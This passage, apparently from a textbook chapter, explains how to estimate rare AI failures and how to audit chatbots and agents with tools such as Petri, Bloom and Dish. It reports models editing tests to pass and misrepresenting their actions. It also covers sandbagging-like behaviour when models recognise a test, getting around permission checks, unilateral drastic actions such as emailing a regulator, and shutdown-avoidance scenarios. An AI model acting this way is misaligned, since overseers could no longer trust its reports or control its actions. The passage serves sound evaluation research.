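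In the TensorFuzz experiment, random search found no NaN in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. If the samples were independent, this result bounds the failure rate at about 3 in a million, but only for inputs chosen the way that search chose them. TensorFuzz chose inputs differently and found a failure every time.

Reweighting can correct for the wrong distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in actual use, and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

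Pr(failure in use) = average over the test inputs of [p(x) / q(x)] × F(x)

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. It lets a tester concentrate on difficult inputs without exaggerating the failure rate.

For example, suppose strong glare affects 1 percent of the pictures at a passport gate. The tester runs 500 pictures with glare, of which 50 fail, and 500 without, of which one fails. The raw failure rate is 5.1 percent. Each picture with glare has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate is

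(50 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98) / 1,000 ≈ 0.3 percent

Two thirds of this estimate comes from the single failure without glare, so it is still very uncertain. The tester would have to run more ordinary pictures to improve it.

Reweighting can't correct for the generator that never draws old faces, because the test contains no old faces to reweight. It also requires the ratio p(x)/q(x). A tester can often work this out for categories, such as glare or no glare, or for sentences from a template, but doing so for whole photographs is nearly impossible. If a density model is off by 0.01 bits per colour value, the probability it assigns to a 64 by 64 picture is wrong by a factor of about 2^123.

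### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures would be serious even at a rate of one in a billion, which is too rare to estimate in practice by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem. They fed random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, to language models with one, two and four layers. For each model and type of string, they tested methods for estimating how often the model would rank each of 256 target tokens first as its prediction. They ran each model on 4.3 billion strings to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

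Two of their methods use importance sampling. One calculates how much each token at each position raises the target's score, and draws the helpful tokens more often. The other takes a random walk through possible strings, replacing one token at a time and favouring strings that give the target a high score. The probability p(x) is known for both methods because the researchers defined the distribution themselves.

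Another method estimates the probability of the target without searching for a string that produces it. It records the model's activations just before the final step in 65,536 runs and splits each run's activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

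Importance sampling did best in these experiments, followed by the recombination method. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton still see a use for methods that don't need to find a failure. For example, if a model returned a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

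Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and got a different ranking. Importance sampling often found no string for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. The recombination method never returned zero, but it overestimated the rarest probabilities because the two parts are not really independent.

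Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large population of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to ranking first. It discards the low-scoring activations, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly, and repeats the process until the target token ranks first. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, 30 rounds give 2^-30, or about one in a billion.

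The best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. When the penalties were roughly equal, the new method did best on two of the models and tied with recombination on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error in an audit of a dangerous failure. The true values are also imprecise for the rarest events, since a one-in-a-billion event happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

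Predicting one token from a random string is very different from a chatbot giving dangerous advice. Parulekar and Liu describe newer work by Angell and colleagues that is closer to the second case. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed question. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives such replies more readily, then reweight the samples. The weights are much easier to obtain for language models than for photographs, because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

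A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to users who ask millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues calculate the probability that a model gives a particular harmful output to each test question, even if that probability is tiny. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the harmful output is for the worst questions in a much larger set.

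For example, suppose one question in 10 has a probability above 10^-8, one in 100 has a probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4.5. Each time the questions become ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks by a quarter. Three more steps take it to -1.9, so about one question in a million should produce the harmful output with a probability above 1 in 80. The method can predict this even if all 1,000 tested questions have probabilities far below 1 in 80. If each probability p is converted to -log(-log p), the values in this example lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare the questions are. The method fits such a line to the highest probabilities observed.

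The forecasts worked for behaviours that had not appeared in the test. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the probabilities, somewhat underestimated the highest ones and so greatly underestimated how many questions would exceed a given probability. Both methods depend on users asking the same sorts of question as the testers did. If a trick for getting round the model's safeguards spreads online, the operational profile changes and the forecast no longer applies.

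## Testing chatbots and agents with generated conversations

A tester can write a restaurant review in full before running the model. A conversation is a harder input, because each new message has to fit what the model has just written. Let s be the scenario, x_t what the model receives at turn t, and y_t its response. The tester needs a function g that produces the next input,

x_(t+1) = g(s, x_1, y_1, ..., x_t, y_t)

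for responses that nobody can predict.

Testing an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a file reader or a command line, is harder still. Every tool call needs a result, and all the results have to describe the same world. If the agent lists a folder and sees a file called `sales.csv`, the file must open, and a row the agent deletes at turn 5 must still be missing at turn 25. If each turn has a 98 percent chance of fitting all the earlier ones, a conversation of 30 turns has about a 55 percent chance of being consistent throughout.

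Testers often have another language model play the user and make up the tool results. Real software would keep its own files consistent, but someone would have to set it up for each scenario, and a test shouldn't send real emails or delete a company's data.

### An audit step by step

Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for such tests, in October 2025. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Version 3.0 came out in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic gave the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that other companies would see the results as neutral.

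An audit involves three models: the target (the system under test), an auditor that runs the scenario, and an LLM judge. The example below uses a scenario from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026).

1. The tester gives the auditor a short instruction. (Petri's developers call this a seed, but it describes a scenario and is not an example input.) Here it asks for a plotting library with a real bug and a failing test. The test also contains a condition that no repair can satisfy.
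2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation, and defines some tools.
3. Playing the user, the auditor asks the target to fix the code without changing the test.
4. The target replies or calls a tool. If it opens a file, the auditor makes up the contents.
5. The auditor reads the response and continues. It can also return to an earlier turn and try a different approach, so an audit may have several branches.
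6. When the auditor stops or reaches the turn limit, the judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on a list of traits, such as deceiving the user.

A good response would tell the user that the test can't pass. If the target quietly edits the test instead, it has violated a clear instruction. The judge can detect this without being able to repair the library.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives results for 181 instructions. Two auditors ran each instruction once on each model, and judges from three companies scored every transcript, which makes 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 deceived users unusually often, taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the auditor asked. A fixed list of questions would probably miss this pattern, because the question that exposes it depends on what the model did earlier.

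Anthropic says the scores are mainly meaningful for comparing models, because the size of a score depends on how many of the instructions could provoke a given behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. The scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use.

A more recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts instructing it to lie when the lie seemed fairly harmless.

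### Measuring one behaviour

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) studies one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri explores many. It starts with a description of the behaviour instead of a scenario. One model analyses the description and invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. An auditor plays them out, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom now works as an addition to Petri in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, where it writes the instructions and scoring criteria and Petri runs the audits.

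Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours, including self-preservation and a tendency to encourage users' delusions, in 16 models. They used three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model, for a total of 19,200 conversations. The whole project took a few days.

Bloom's developers tested it by planting faults. They used system prompts to give a model ten unusual habits, one at a time, and hid those prompts from the auditor and judge. Bloom scored the altered model clearly higher than the unaltered one for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit when the tester has described it, but weaker evidence that it can detect weak habits or ones nobody has thought to describe.

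Bloom also tested whether models favour their own work. The auditor shows the target several options, says that the target produced one of them, and asks which is best. Bloom ranked four Claude models by this bias in the same order as an earlier test by Anthropic. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason reduced the bias, mostly because the model noticed the conflict of interest more often and declined to judge its own option.

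The choice of auditor can greatly change the results. One planted habit was to become increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The altered model scored about 6 points higher than the unaltered one with most auditors, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5 as the auditor. A low elicitation rate may therefore mean the auditor is bad at bringing out the behaviour.

Rankings of models can change too. Gupta and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every set-up ranks the models identically and 0 if there is no agreement. For self-preference, W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but 0.38 when they varied how much the auditing models reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every set-up, so that result is more trustworthy than the order of the other three.

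### Comparing the judge with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the hand scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.86 correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. The comparison also favours these two models because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes.

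A high rank correlation doesn't show that the elicitation rate is right. A judge that added 2 points to every score of 8 or less would rank the transcripts almost perfectly, but every 5 and 6 would become a 7 or 8 and count as a case of the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores separately. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most often on low and high scores, and the few large disagreements showed no consistent pattern.

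Human readers can also make mistakes. In a LessWrong forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some coding transcripts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. They looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2's account of its solution sounded honest. On a closer look, the numbers in the account differed from those in the code, and the grader had been right. People who check a grader's verdicts on an agent need to compare the agent's account of its work with what it did.

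### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a face recogniser, a language model might behave differently when it detects a test. An unrealistic picture of a face may waste a tester's time, but if a language model is more careful in conversations that look like tests, an artificial scenario will make it seem safer than it is. A valid input for these audits must therefore make sense and also lead the model to behave as it would in real use.

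The simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often a model writes that it suspects a test. In Bloom's 2025 experiments, only four of the 16 models did so regularly: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more of these remarks than in earlier models. Counting remarks misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. In the Mythos 5 card from the same month, Anthropic reported significant recognition, which the model didn't always put into words.

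Anthropic therefore also has an investigator review each audit transcript with tools for interpreting the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a particular choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post mainly criticises the system card for giving little idea of whether recognising a test made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

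The missing information matters a lot. Let a be the share of audits that the model recognises, r1 its rate of misbehaviour in those audits, and r2 its rate in real use. If it behaves normally in the audits it doesn't recognise, the measured rate is

m = a × r1 + (1 - a) × r2

Suppose a model fails 10 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise an audit (r2) and 2 percent of the time when it does (r1). If it recognises 43 percent of audits (a), the measured failure rate is 6.6 percent. If a later model recognises 90 percent but is otherwise the same, the measured rate is 2.8 percent, and the developer may think the model has improved. If r1 and r2 are equal, recognition doesn't affect the measured rate.

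One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. This cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Being told about a test may also have a different effect from suspecting one.

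Adding the line tests a metamorphic relation, which is that a consistent model should cheat equally often with and without it. Fable 5.1 nearly satisfied this relation, although it cheated more than half the time.

### Measuring realism

Models asked whether a transcript comes from a test can mistake real use for a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently classified some real coding sessions as tests. It was especially likely to judge a real conversation to be a test when the user asked for something harmful.

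They therefore had a judge compare one audit transcript with one real transcript and decide which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50 percent. For Petri's standard audits of reward hacking, in which a coding model cheats to pass its tests, the rate was 4.6 percent with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

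The win rate depends on the judge and on the real transcripts. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had each target model judge its own audits. In one of their experiments, the standard audits had a win rate of 3 percent with Claude Opus 4.7 but 66 percent with the smaller Haiku 4.5, which evidently judged the audits more realistic than the real transcripts. If all the real transcripts show routine programming, the judge can also pick out the audit by its dramatic subject, even if every file and message in it is convincing.

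Ahlqvist and colleagues expect the win rate to overstate how often a model recognises a test during an audit, because the judge knows that one of the two transcripts is artificial. Counting the model's own remarks understates it, so the true rate is probably between the two.

### Making audits more realistic

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. It also rewrote the auditor's instructions to include more background, such as specific names and places, so that the auditor had less to invent. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced written signs that the model recognized it was being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. The filter alone reduced them by 37.2 percent and the new instructions alone by 21.7 percent.

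Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. In 50 reward-hacking audits, this raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger, more detailed project is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

Real materials help less when the scenario itself looks like a test. In one audit, the scenario revealed to the target that a newer model was about to replace it and gave it a chance to prevent the shutdown. Using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 percent, and adding the materials to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3 percent. Real materials also did little for ordinary chats, where only the user's message could be made more realistic.

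Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an addition to Petri 3.0, runs the target inside software that programmers use, such as Claude Code. That software supplies its real system prompt and tools, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate them. The tester can also load a real code project so that the target reads real files.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested Dish along with a method called critique refinement. In the version they used most, the auditor drafts four possible messages. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts go into a knockout. By this description, each message takes about 31 model calls instead of the usual one.

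The table gives their realism win rates. Dish applies only to coding, so they tested it on a separate set of 24 coding scenarios.

| Target | All scenarios, standard | All scenarios, critique refinement | Coding, standard | Coding, Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

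Combining Dish with a version of critique refinement gave the best results on the coding scenarios, such as 9 percent for GPT-5.5. All these rates are still far below 50 percent.

The gains from critique refinement are partly circular, because a copy of the target chooses the messages it finds most realistic and the same model then judges the realism of the finished audit. Zhu and colleagues' face experiment had a similar weakness, because the recognisers under test supplied the evidence that the pictures were valid. The circularity is easier to defend in critique refinement, since the aim is to convince this particular model. Two outside judges also found fewer written signs of recognition, although GPT-5.5 had shown few to begin with.

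To separate the realism of the setting from that of the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Neither method alone reached a win rate of 20 percent on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The tasks were ordinary, so something about the simulated work itself must have revealed that these were audits.

### Realistic audits can test something else

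Making a scenario more realistic can change what it tests, much as altering a picture can change its correct label. When Anthropic made audits more realistic in Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers read the transcripts and found that opportunities for such actions now came later and among more routine material, and that some models had missed them.

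Critique refinement also makes audits follow their instructions less closely. On GPT-5.5, the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the drop to GPT-5.5's criticism of the drafts. Only about 9 percent of its comments took account of what the audit was meant to test, compared with 49 percent of Opus 4.8's, so its advice often steered the auditor off the subject. The gains in realism remained among audits that stayed close to their instructions.

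The overall score for worrying behaviour was higher in the realistic audits than in the standard ones for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lower for GPT-5.5. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, usually when it had proof of wrongdoing, an order to ignore it, and no human to contact. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions. Opus 4.8 had more long, routine jobs in the realistic audits, and it more often reported actions it had not performed or skipped a required approval.

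Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both faced new situations, not just more convincing versions of the old ones, so the results don't show that Opus 4.8 had been hiding its bad behaviour and GPT-5.5 had not. Kissane and colleagues kept the task much the same and found that greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, but they warn that other models and tasks might give different results.

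### Breadth and blind spots

The best argument for automated audits, which Anthropic made when it released Petri, is that people can't write and run enough conversations by hand. Hand-made tests also go out of date because they can end up in the training data of new models, as Anthropic noted when it introduced Bloom. A tool can write new scenarios each time. And since the auditor reacts to the target, it can follow up on behaviour the tester did not expect, such as Grok 4's false accounts of its own actions.

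More turns help with this kind of search. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches, which cost about as much as critique refinement. The worst branch usually showed more worrying behaviour than an audit with critique refinement, but it was much less realistic. They recommend extra turns for finding as much bad behaviour as possible in current models, and critique refinement if the tester suspects that a model is behaving well only because it recognises the test.

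The main objection is that, as with other generators and judges, the auditor, judge and target may share blind spots. Using models from several companies, as Petri 2.0 did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues add that Bloom is a poor way to check whether code works or a difficult calculation is right, because the judge may not be able to tell. They also point out that tests with simulated tools can't reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences.

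A developer can avoid much of the simulation by starting from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that takes the beginning of a real conversation, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. Signs that the model recognized it was being tested were about as rare as in ordinary use. However, outside testers rarely have access to such conversations, and the rest of the original conversation may not fit the new model's response.

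Developers can also monitor real use. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model got around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These and related incidents made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. Monitoring doesn't require invented users or files, but developers find a problem only after the model has caused it.
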